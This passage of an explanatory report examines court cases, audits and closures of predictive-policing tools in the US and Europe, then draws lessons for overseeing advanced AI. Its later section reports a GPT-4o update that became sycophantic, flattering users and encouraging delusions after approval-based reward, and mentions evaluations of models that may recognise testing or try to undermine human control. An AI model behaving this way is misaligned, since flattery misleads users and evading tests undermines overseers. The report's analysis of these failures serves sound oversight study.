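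The department argued that anyone with the algorithm's code or weights could combine them with public data to reproduce its forecasts, which might endanger officers. The Brennan Center then dropped its request for the code and asked for past inputs and forecasts. Jaffe found no expert evidence that releasing old forecasts or the developer's notes would threaten the department's computer systems. She ordered the department to release both, along with the vendor emails, and asked to see the summary of the vendor trial privately before deciding whether the department had to release it.

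After narrowing its request, the Brennan Center asked for the input data too late, so Jaffe refused to order its release and told the center to file a new request. That request sought the records fed into the department's six algorithms. NYPD (2018) rejected it, saying it did not "reasonably describe" a record that staff could search for. Without the inputs, outsiders could not check whether discovered incidents had influenced the forecasts.

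### What New York released

The department began releasing documents in November 2018 and finished in April 2019, almost three years after the original request. The Brennan Center says it received about 2,600 pages in all.

The records show that the three vendors wanted different data for the same task. According to the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Third Party Vendors* (2021), PredPol asked only for the type, time and place of past crimes. Azavea, which then owned HunchLab, also wanted the locations of places such as schools, pawn shops and methadone clinics. Keystats asked for the number of stop-and-frisk encounters and of people on parole or probation. It planned to add census data on income, place of birth, household language, divorce and receipt of food stamps. Some of these could act as substitutes for race or national origin, so knowing only that a city uses "predictive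 policing" reveals little about what data its software uses.

They also show how hard it is to run a fair comparison. The Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021) describes a trial that ran from late April to early June 2016. Each vendor had to pick five 300-foot squares for every precinct, shift and crime type from a grid the police had drawn. PredPol objected that the grid included squares where crime was practically impossible. The police refused to change it because they wanted to judge all vendors equally. PredPol withdrew in May, saying the work was no longer a "strategic fit".

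In internal notes, the NYPD compared its algorithm with a map of the previous 28 days' hot spots. In the first two crime categories listed, the algorithm's top ten boxes captured 7.2 and 14.9 percent of complaints, compared with 3.2 and 7.5 percent for the map. According to the notes, the algorithm beat the map for shootings and for every major crime tested. This is a respectable result, but as in the Los Angeles trial, the map used only a short crime history.

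The Brennan Center got much less from one part of the order than it had hoped. In April 2019, a police official swore that the forecasting tool did not "store, maintain, or recreate past output predictions". The department released some maps and data but could not supply most of its past forecasts, so nobody could check them against later crimes or compare them across neighbourhoods, as The Markup did with PredPol's. A court can order an agency to release records under a disclosure law, but the law doesn't require the agency to keep them.

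After the ruling, the Brennan Center again asked a judge to make the department hand over documents. It made this request in its *Petitioner’s Memorandum Of Law In Support Of Its Motion To Compel Production* (2025), part of a second records case that dated from 2023. In another brief in that case, it disputed exemptions for investigative techniques and internal deliberations, which the department had also claimed in 2016.

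### A wrong face match in Detroit

Robert Williams had a simpler case than the Pasco plaintiffs because the police had arrested the wrong man. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him at home in front of his family for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry frame of security video to his old driving licence photograph. Police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

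The line-up effectively repeated the software's match rather than independently confirming it. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who knew the thief only from that video was likely to pick him too, even if he was innocent.

Williams learned about the match because detectives showed him the images while questioning him. He sued in April 2021 and settled in June 2024 for $300,000. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need other reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

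These terms go further than Pasco's. They apply to every future suspect, let police keep using the technology and specify which step must change. The case review can also identify people who never learned that software had led police to them. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until 2028, after which the protection depends on whether Detroit keeps the rules.

### Gunshot alerts and police stops in Chicago

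A gunshot alert gives police a location but doesn't identify a suspect, so courts must decide whether being nearby justifies a stop. To stop someone, US police need *reasonable suspicion*, meaning specific facts that point to a particular person. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers Chicago upheld a stop in Peoria, Illinois, where officers had received ShotSpotter alerts and an emergency call, and saw a car leaving the scene on a quiet street at night. The judges doubted that a single alert alone would have been enough.

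In July 2022, the MacArthur Justice Center, a public interest law firm, brought a proposed class action against Chicago. One plaintiff, Michael Williams, had spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge that relied partly on ShotSpotter evidence before prosecutors dropped the charge for lack of evidence. The suit also challenged the practice of stopping people near alerts. Chicago officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after only about one alert in ten, so an alert alone is a weak reason to suspect someone nearby.

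Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. This removed much of the purpose of a court order against the system, but it did not resolve whether past stops were lawful. That question matters to other cities because a court order can end one city's use of a tool without deciding how far an alert can justify suspicion.

### Two European rulings on the law behind a system

In the Pasco case, the court let the written policy stand, and the plaintiffs had to prove harm from each visit. Courts in the Netherlands and Germany instead asked whether the law authorising a system contained enough safeguards, so the people challenging it did not have to show that the system had made a mistake about them.

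The Dutch case concerned SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, which the government used to look for welfare and tax fraud. It combined records from different agencies on subjects such as work, benefits, housing and debt, and flagged people for investigation. Civil rights groups sued in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Dutch law lets organisations bring a case to protect the interests of a wider group, so the groups did not need a client whom the system had wrongly flagged.

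The government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 without seeing them. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it could not verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated. People were also not automatically told that SyRI had processed their data. The court held that the legislation did not strike the fair balance between the public interest and private life that the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

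Secrecy therefore hurt the government's case. Jaffe had also required the agency to justify its secrecy, but the penalty for failing to do so in New York was an order to release documents. The court in The Hague ruled that the law itself had no binding force, and the government did not appeal. The ruling took just under two years, about half as long as the Pasco case. However, the public learned little more about the model from it, and it did not establish whether SyRI had treated anyone unfairly.

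Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in February 2023 on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to search and combine their databases. Hesse already used a Palantir product, while Hamburg had not yet used such a system. A person who challenges a German law must normally show that it affects them directly, but the court accepts complaints against secret police powers from people who are likely enough to be affected, since they may never learn that officers have analysed their data. The ruling came more than three years after the first complaint, which dated from 2019.

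The judges mainly considered what the laws allowed, so they had little need to compel evidence about particular searches. Combining databases can produce new information about people, including victims and witnesses who had no reason to expect it. The court held that this can be constitutional, but that the conditions must be stricter when police may combine more data or use more powerful analysis. Both laws allowed far-reaching analysis to prevent future crimes without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger.

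The court struck down Hamburg's provision before police had used it, which a lawsuit based on individual harm could not have done. But it let Hesse's police continue under tighter conditions until the state passed a new law, which it had to do by 30 September 2023. The ruling changed when police could use the software and on whose data, but the court did not test whether the software's results were accurate.

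## What happened to the programmes after criticism

Police chiefs, a mayor and a vendor closed the programmes in Los Angeles and Chicago without a court order. Their reasons often had little to do with the criticism.

An agency under criticism can *repair* a programme by keeping the tool and changing the rules around it, *withdraw* the programme and put nothing in its place, *replace* it with a similar practice under another name, or *continue* it. Several programmes went through more than one of these responses.

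| Programme | Early public warning | Main finding | Time from warning to end | Outcome | Operator's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation LASER, Los Angeles | July 2018, public hearing | March 2019: inconsistent selection and poor records | 9 months | List withdrawn, zones replaced | Inconsistent data |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | 2016, Oakland simulation | March 2019: effect on crime could not be measured | More than 3 years | Repair, then replacement | Pandemic budget cuts |
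| Risk scores, Chicago | 2016, study of the first version | January 2020: scores unreliable | About 3 years | Scores withdrawn, home visits continued | A RAND review |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | August 2021, official audit | August 2021: evidence of gun crime after about one alert in ten | 3 years | Continued use, then withdrawal | The mayor called it ineffective |
| Geolitica (formerly PredPol) | 2016, Oakland simulation | 2021: forecasts concentrated in Black, Latino and poorer areas | About 7 years | Company closed, customers moved to a similar product | None given to The Markup |

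### One audit and two outcomes in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police stopped issuing their "chronic offender" lists in August 2018, the month the Police Commission ordered its review. The public didn't find out until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). On 9 April, commissioners questioned the rest of LASER at a hearing, and the next day Chief Michel Moore and other leaders ended it. The department's spokesman said the data had been inconsistent and that the department wanted to reassess it.

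The same audit had covered PredPol, but Moore kept it. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reports that commissioner Dale Bonner asked at the April hearing why the department would not pause its location forecasts until it had fixed them. Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. Bonner compared fixing the forecasts while still using them to "working on your car as it drives down the highway".

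In October 2019, the department responded to criticism by promising a new unit to oversee its data programmes, a manual, consultation with community groups and regular reports on the people and places it targeted. Commissioners voted 3-0 to accept the changes. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019) reports that a fourth commissioner had recused herself because PredPol had given her nonprofit $7,500 in 2014.

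The auditors had been unable to judge PredPol because its dosage records conflicted. Oddly, one of the department's changes was to tell officers to stop logging their time in the boxes. This removed a flawed record without adding a better one, although the department also had GPS data. An assistant chief expected measurable results in early 2020.

In a memo dated 15 April 2020, quoted by BuzzFeed News, Los Angeles police chief Michel Moore ended the department's use of PredPol immediately, citing the city's financial crisis and a freeze on new contracts. He put the projected cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020).

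The department kept forecasting where crime would occur. Its own guide, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021), describes PredPol's successor. Analysts use crime data to pick "Neighborhood Engagement Areas", which have crime problems and little contact between residents and police. They also use "algorithm-generated density maps" for property crime. The main inputs are the type, place, date and time of each incident, much as they were for PredPol, though the guide also allows "any other necessary elements". Moore's plans in 2019 had included looking for "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet (Audacy, *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*, 2019), the size of a PredPol box.

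Police also continued to monitor dosage, the time officers spend in targeted areas. A system called Automated Officer Location Capture tracks officers through the day so that supervisors can check that they spend enough time in "focus areas". If the system works, it could provide the records that the auditors lacked.

Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told the crowd at the October 2019 meeting that the department was "sanitizing" its programmes by dropping words like "dosage". His criticism had some merit for the place-based work. The person-based work changed more, because officers lost the points system and the bulletins, but Moore said they would go back to older methods, such as keeping track of people on parole or recently out of jail. The guide also makes commanders accountable for fair treatment and public sentiment as well as for crime figures, but we can't tell from it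 whether officers changed how they behaved.

### Chicago's list and its gunshot contract

Chicago's police told the city's inspector general in August 2019 that they would retire the risk scores. The federal grant ended on 30 September, the police stopped using the scores on 1 November, and the inspector general published an advisory on 23 January 2020. The advisory's publication therefore can't have caused the closure, though the department already knew that auditors were examining the programme.

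A police spokesman gave a different reason, telling reporters that the department had acted after RAND reviewed the programme in 2019. According to the Associated Press, RAND's researchers thought the model might identify people at higher risk of being shot, but they also thought the scores went out of date quickly and took too much time to maintain.

The expiring grant explains the timing better. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that, as late as January 2019, the department had no plan for running the model once the money and its partnership with the Illinois Institute of Technology ended. The department also lacked the algorithm, so it could not have run the model alone. The programme could therefore lapse without anyone deciding that the scores were wrong or unfair.

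The visits that the scores had informed continued, and the Custom Notification Program still took referrals by other routes. The people visited faced the same risk of harsher charges if they were later arrested. The inspector general urged the department to delete old scores from its databases, confirm that outside agencies had lost access, and check whether the methods officers used instead had any evidence behind them. The last check matters because officers still choose whom to visit after a department withdraws a score, and their private judgement is harder to audit than a formula.

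Chicago kept ShotSpotter for three years after the critical audit of August 2021. Brandon Johnson promised during his 2023 mayoral campaign to end the contract, and he took office that May. In February 2024, the City of Chicago (2024) announced that it would not renew the contract and would stop using the system on 22 September.

Four days before the shutdown, the council voted 33 to 14 to keep ShotSpotter, but Johnson vetoed the decision, The DePaulia reports. The company said it was an "undeniable fact that ShotSpotter saves lives". Johnson called the system ineffective, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's ShotSpotter program officially expires* (2024). The audit supported neither claim, because it did not measure lives saved or establish how many alerts were real gunfire.

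### Where Geolitica's customers went

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers, arranged to buy some of its intellectual property and moved its customers to a similar product. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had neither wanted nor bought the source code for Geolitica's predictions.

The criticised formula may therefore no longer be in use, but SoundThinking still offered to direct patrols for the departments that had used it. Its product, ResourceRouter, grew out of HunchLab, the software used in the Philadelphia trial. That trial was too small to show whether the forecasts reduced crime, and the product has changed since, so customers moved from one weakly tested system to another.

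SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled in 2024, and attributed the growth to new features and police staffing shortages. Former Geolitica customers may account for part of the increase, in which case the increase overstates new demand.

Vendors have also changed how they describe their products. SoundThinking sells ResourceRouter as a "patrol operations" tool. In KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* (2020), PredPol's chief executive said the "predictive" aspect was only a small part of the company's work, and the company dropped the word from its name the following year. Someone searching a city's contracts for "predictive policing" could now miss these products.

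Geolitica did not answer The Markup's questions, so its reasons for closing are unclear, though it plausibly closed because it had lost customers. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 2019 many departments had dropped the software because they found that it did not reduce crime and gave officers little information they didn't already have. Elgin's police chief wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. Plainfield had paid for the forecasts but hardly used them.

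### Audits, budgets and protest

Los Angeles comes closest to a test of an audit's effect, because LASER and PredPol had the same police chief, commissioners and protesters, and the same report criticised both. LASER ended about a month after the report came out and PredPol lasted another year, so the audit alone can't explain when PredPol ended. LASER may have been harder to defend because it named individuals, and the auditors could show that many of them had little record of violence.

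The budget doesn't fully explain PredPol's end either. The pandemic forced the department to make cuts, but the 2021 guide still lists Palantir among the department's tools. PredPol was easy to give up because nobody could show that it worked. Andrew Ferguson, the law professor, told KQED that after ten years and "enough public pressure" it was "an easy decision to just pull the plug". Khan credited the campaign against the software. Campaigners had at least helped bring about the audit, since the commission ordered it a few weeks after they spoke at the 2018 meeting.

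Most likely, protest led to the audit, the audit took away the department's best defence, and the pandemic determined when the programme ended. In Chicago, the scores ended when a grant expired, and voters elected a mayor who wanted to get rid of ShotSpotter. There is no good evidence in any of the five cases that an audit alone was enough to end a programme, though LASER comes close. Critical findings seem to have had the most effect when officials already had to make a decision about a grant, contract or budget.

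Five famous cases can't establish a general rule, and official explanations are weak evidence of motive. A police chief who blames the budget for ending a programme avoids conceding that the critics were right, and can more easily buy a similar system later than one who has admitted that the forecasts were biased or useless.

### The case for targeted patrols

Moore argued in 2019 that the data programmes had helped bring the lowest crime rates in years, and that the police needed some way to focus their efforts. "If not this, then what?" he asked commissioners. The auditors could not connect the falling crime rate to either programme, so it is poor support for his argument.

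There is better evidence for the general idea of sending police to places with a lot of crime, however a department finds them. In a 2019 review of this approach, known as hot-spot policing, the criminologist Anthony Braga and colleagues collected 78 tests, of which 62 reported notable reductions in crime or disorder. Crime usually did not just move to nearby areas. These findings are a good reason for police to keep targeted patrols, but they don't particularly support paying for a daily forecast.

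Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, make a similar distinction. They doubt the value of "real-time" hot spots because few crimes occur in any small area over a short period, but they note that police can find lasting hot spots of violence by combining their own records with hospital and ambulance data. Hospital records would also count some victims who never call the police, partly filling one of the gaps that distort forecasts.

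If that is right, a city that drops the software but keeps patrolling its long-standing hot spots probably loses little crime prevention. The replacement in Los Angeles is then easier to defend as crime prevention than its critics allow, but it doesn't address residents' complaints about how officers treated them.

### What a city ban covers

Santa Cruz, California, was among the first American cities to adopt predictive policing and to ban it. The council voted unanimously for the ban on 23 June 2020, in an ordinance that also covered face recognition. The city's police had already stopped using the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. Mills supported the ban and said that predictive policing had put officers in conflict with communities.

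The ban therefore kept any later chief from quietly buying the software again, rather than closing a working programme. Mills spoke of a ban lasting until the technology was "peer reviewed and scientifically proven", which would allow its return.

City bans have other limits. They bind only the city's own police, not county sheriffs, state troopers or federal agents working on the same streets. A later council can repeal them. A ban must also define what it prohibits, and it is hard to write a definition that covers PredPol but still allows an analyst to map last month's burglaries.

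### The European ban on some person-based prediction

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some crime predictions about people but not about places. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

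The American programmes show how much depends on the wording:

- *PredPol* scored squares on a map, so it would fall outside the ban. If police used someone's home address to rate that person's risk of offending, the answer could change.
- *Chicago's model* is much closer to the prohibited practice, because it rated individuals from their age and records. Police could still argue that officers made the final decision and used other information, so that no prediction rested "solely" on profiling. Its forecasts of who would be shot are a separate matter, since the article covers only the risk of offending.
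- *The lists in Pasco County and the original LASER scheme* used points that staff added up by hand. They may not count as AI at all, because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

A law can cover a more careful statistical model but not a crude list, even though deputies can use either to visit the same homes.

Person-based tools that fall outside the ban can still be "high-risk". This category includes systems that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim, or their risk of offending when the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling. The makers and users of these systems have duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Purely place-based forecasting isn't on the Act's list of high-risk police uses, so these duties probably wouldn't have applied to PredPol's boxes either.

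The start date for the rules on high-risk systems is less settled than the start date for the ban. The Act as adopted applied most of the duties from 2 August 2026, but set a deadline of August 2030 for systems already on the market and intended for public authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for policing and similar uses. The proposal did not change the start date of the ban on person-based prediction.

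The Act's restrictions may be loose even as written. Jorgensen and colleagues report that critics consider the exceptions for law enforcement broad enough to permit many of the practices the Act appears to restrict.

### British plans in 2026

Britain, which is outside the EU, is investing in crime prediction. In August 2025 its government announced a competition, with £4 million in initial funding, to develop a live crime map of England and Wales by 2030. The map is meant to show where crimes such as knife attacks are likely to happen, so that police and councils can step in early.

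The plan combines place-based and person-based forecasting. Its output is a map, but the government proposed to use criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders as well as the locations of past incidents. A forecast could then flag a street because of who lives there, which PredPol's published formula could not do directly.

Other plans cover investigation and paperwork. International Business Times UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes a national AI hub, announced in June, that could free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers by speeding up investigations and automating administration. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that police are developing tools with Palantir to analyse mobile phone data, alongside a large increase in data sharing between forces. These tools don't make forecasts, but shared data could make person-based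 scoring easier to build later.

Little compels police forces to disclose which algorithmic tools they use. Britain's public register of such tools is mandatory for central government departments but optional for police forces. By 2025 it held only two records from police forces, according to Jorgensen and colleagues.

They also held a workshop to test what people would accept, where 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and four academics discussed 13 uses of AI in mixed groups. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping put it at medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated predictive profiling of individuals called it unacceptable, and their objections were more about the idea itself than about how well it might work.

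The participants came largely through a police programme on racial equality, so they don't represent the public or the police as a whole. Still, half of them worked for the police, and they distinguished between places and people in roughly the same way as the EU.

### Border Patrol's financial targeting

The newest American case is federal. Cox (2026) revealed in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, an investigation for 404 Media, that the US Border Patrol runs "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams". Cox identified teams in Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas. The teams analyse financial activity and other data, then pass names to local police, who stop drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime.

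One night in May 2026, a Montana state trooper stopped Kyle Olson on Interstate 90. The trooper said the stop was for a partly obstructed licence plate. Police charged Olson with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. Olson works on a licensed cannabis farm in California and told Cox that he was taking marijuana products home to Wisconsin.

Olson learned of the federal role only when prosecutors had to hand over evidence. In one document, a Border Patrol agent wrote that law enforcement databases suggested financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, accused the agency of "parallel construction", or giving a separate reason for a stop to hide the original one.

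According to Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026), a hostile commentary, the agencies defended the work as a sensible way to find criminals. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* reports that Customs and Border Protection, which runs the Border Patrol, has refused to say how it got the financial records. Davis (2026), summarising Cox's article, writes that the agency cited operational security and would not say whether it uses warrants.

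The agent describes reviewing databases, which could mean automatic scoring or a person reading records. The driver at the roadside would have no way of telling which. Techdirt assumes that the agency feeds bank records in bulk to an algorithm, but the agent's statement doesn't establish that. If no software made the prediction, this is closer to ordinary intelligence work than the teams' name suggests.

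Olson's case came to light because it led to charges. A defender could count it as a success, since Olson did have marijuana in the car, but nobody outside the agency can work out how often these stops find anything. That would require a count of all the stops the teams requested, including those where police found nothing. A driver whom police stop, search and let go receives no court documents and has no reason to suspect that Border Patrol was involved. If the local officer records only an obstructed plate, state records won't show Border Patrol's involvement either.

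## What carries over to the oversight of advanced AI

Crime-forecasting software does one job, while the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude draft letters, write software, give personal advice and carry out long tasks on their own. Findings about policing are most likely to apply to these models where problems came from how organisations collected data, gave outsiders access, kept records or responded to criticism. AI companies and government agencies have now produced evidence on all four.

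### Learning from users' approval

The urn model shows that a forecasting system that learns from police patrol data can drift away from the true crime rates. User ratings are a comparable source of data for chatbots.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of it supporting delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

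Developers shape this kind of behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

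A made-up example shows how this can happen. Let Q be the score an answer gets from the main signal, U its score for user approval, and w the weight on approval:

reward = (1 − w)·Q + w·U

Suppose a candid answer has Q = 0.8 and U = 0.5, while a flattering one has Q = 0.5 and U = 0.9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
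| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Two changes that each raise w by 0.2 would look harmless if engineers tested them separately, because the candid answer still scores higher when w is 0.3. When the changes are combined, the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI tested its changes one by one, and each looked beneficial.

Several kinds of testing then missed the problem. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before launch measured it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The small group liked the update, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' doubts.

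The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training has taught a model to win approval, the model will do well on a test that measures approval. Police make the same mistake when they score a forecast against records their own patrols created.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted five days, whereas Los Angeles kept PredPol for a year after auditors found that they couldn't measure its effect.

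The update probably wasn't a runaway feedback loop, because that takes several rounds. Fybish and Susnjak describe two kinds of loop that could have followed. In one, a model's decisions determine which data developers collect for the next version. ChatGPT users can rate only the answers they receive, and people who dislike flattery may leave and stop rating. In the other, the system changes the people who use it, so someone used to constant praise starts to rate candid answers lower. OpenAI withdrew the update before either loop could develop far, and its published account doesn't establish that either had begun.

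The Bogotá simulation is the closer match in policing, because victims' uneven reporting biased its forecasts without a feedback loop. Reweighting can correct patrol records because each one describes a real crime. It can't make thumbs-up ratings show whether an answer was right, because they record only that someone liked it. A developer therefore needs a separate measure of whether answers are right, such as expert review or a check on how the advice turned out.

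### What outsiders can learn at each level of access

Almost everything known about the cause of the GPT-4o failure comes from OpenAI. Users could show that the model flattered them, but they couldn't see the reward signals. Reporters had a similar problem with PredPol, because only one city gave them enough patrol records to test the software's forecasts.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's answers. They distinguish *black-box* access to inputs and outputs, *white-box* access to the model's internal workings, and *outside-the-box* access to material such as training methods, data and the company's own test results. They include details of deployment in the last group, but logs of real use deserve a row of their own because they answer a different question:

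| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts and read the answers | That a failure exists, and how common it is on those prompts |
| Inside the model | Examine its internal activity or retrain a copy | Whether it has an ability that ordinary tests don't bring out |
| Company material | Read training records, internal tests and safety plans | Why a behaviour arose and what the company knew |
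| Deployment records | Follow real uses from request to result | What the system did to people |

Retraining a copy of a model shows why white-box access matters. Suppose a model refuses every request to help with a cyberattack. An auditor who sees only its answers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has it and is refusing to use it. With access to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the auditor can briefly train a copy on a few similar tasks. If the copy quickly becomes good at them, the original model probably already had the skill.

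Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. A company may use a model internally long before release, and a dangerous model could do damage in that time. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

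Apollo Research sells its expertise as an evaluator, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. But the police audits support the second reason. Nobody could have learned from PredPol's formula that Los Angeles was counting parked police cars as patrols of its LASER zones.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave outsiders a kind of access that few police vendors ever allowed. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic calls this "employee-like access" and promises that METR will publish its results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the results, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according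 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

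| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine human control | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
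| Company's control over the report | Redactions, no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator disclose the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's terms are strict, but the group has explained them in unusual detail. Its staff can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working out an answer. They can ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff members. If Transluce disputes a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

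The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will learn the least about the most important models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) does list internal deployment among the four areas its team will examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

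METR's first reports under high access show what such access can add. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would automate AI research, and METR read a private version along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who could only prompt the public models could hardly have reached either conclusion.

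The reports also show what readers lose when a company redacts evidence. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on the missing evidence.

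Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But readers can't check METR's judgement on the points that matter most, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, Chicago's gunshot audit gives the number of alerts and outcomes, so any reader can recalculate the percentage in its summary.

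About six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued for publishing such evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but withheld the prompts and code.

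METR and Transluce lack the legal power that supported oversight of the police. The Los Angeles inspector general had a right to the police department's records, whereas METR and Transluce work by invitation and may not be invited back. When New York's police claimed that documents were trade secrets, a judge made them justify the claim, but Transluce's last appeal is to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board. However, AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than PredPol, whose founders published their formula. A stolen method could help a rival or a criminal build a dangerous model.

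### Records that connect an output to a harm

Auditors in Los Angeles often couldn't tell whether a list had led officers to visit someone, because nobody had recorded the reason for the visit. AI systems produce far more detailed logs than police officers do, but a log of conversations won't by itself show what people did with the answers.

Suppose a benefits officer asks a model to summarise a claimant's file. The summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the officer refuses the claim, and the claimant falls behind on rent. To trace this, an auditor would need:

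- *The exact system:* the model version, the system prompt and the settings on that day.
- *The input:* the request and every document the model received, including the doctor's letter.
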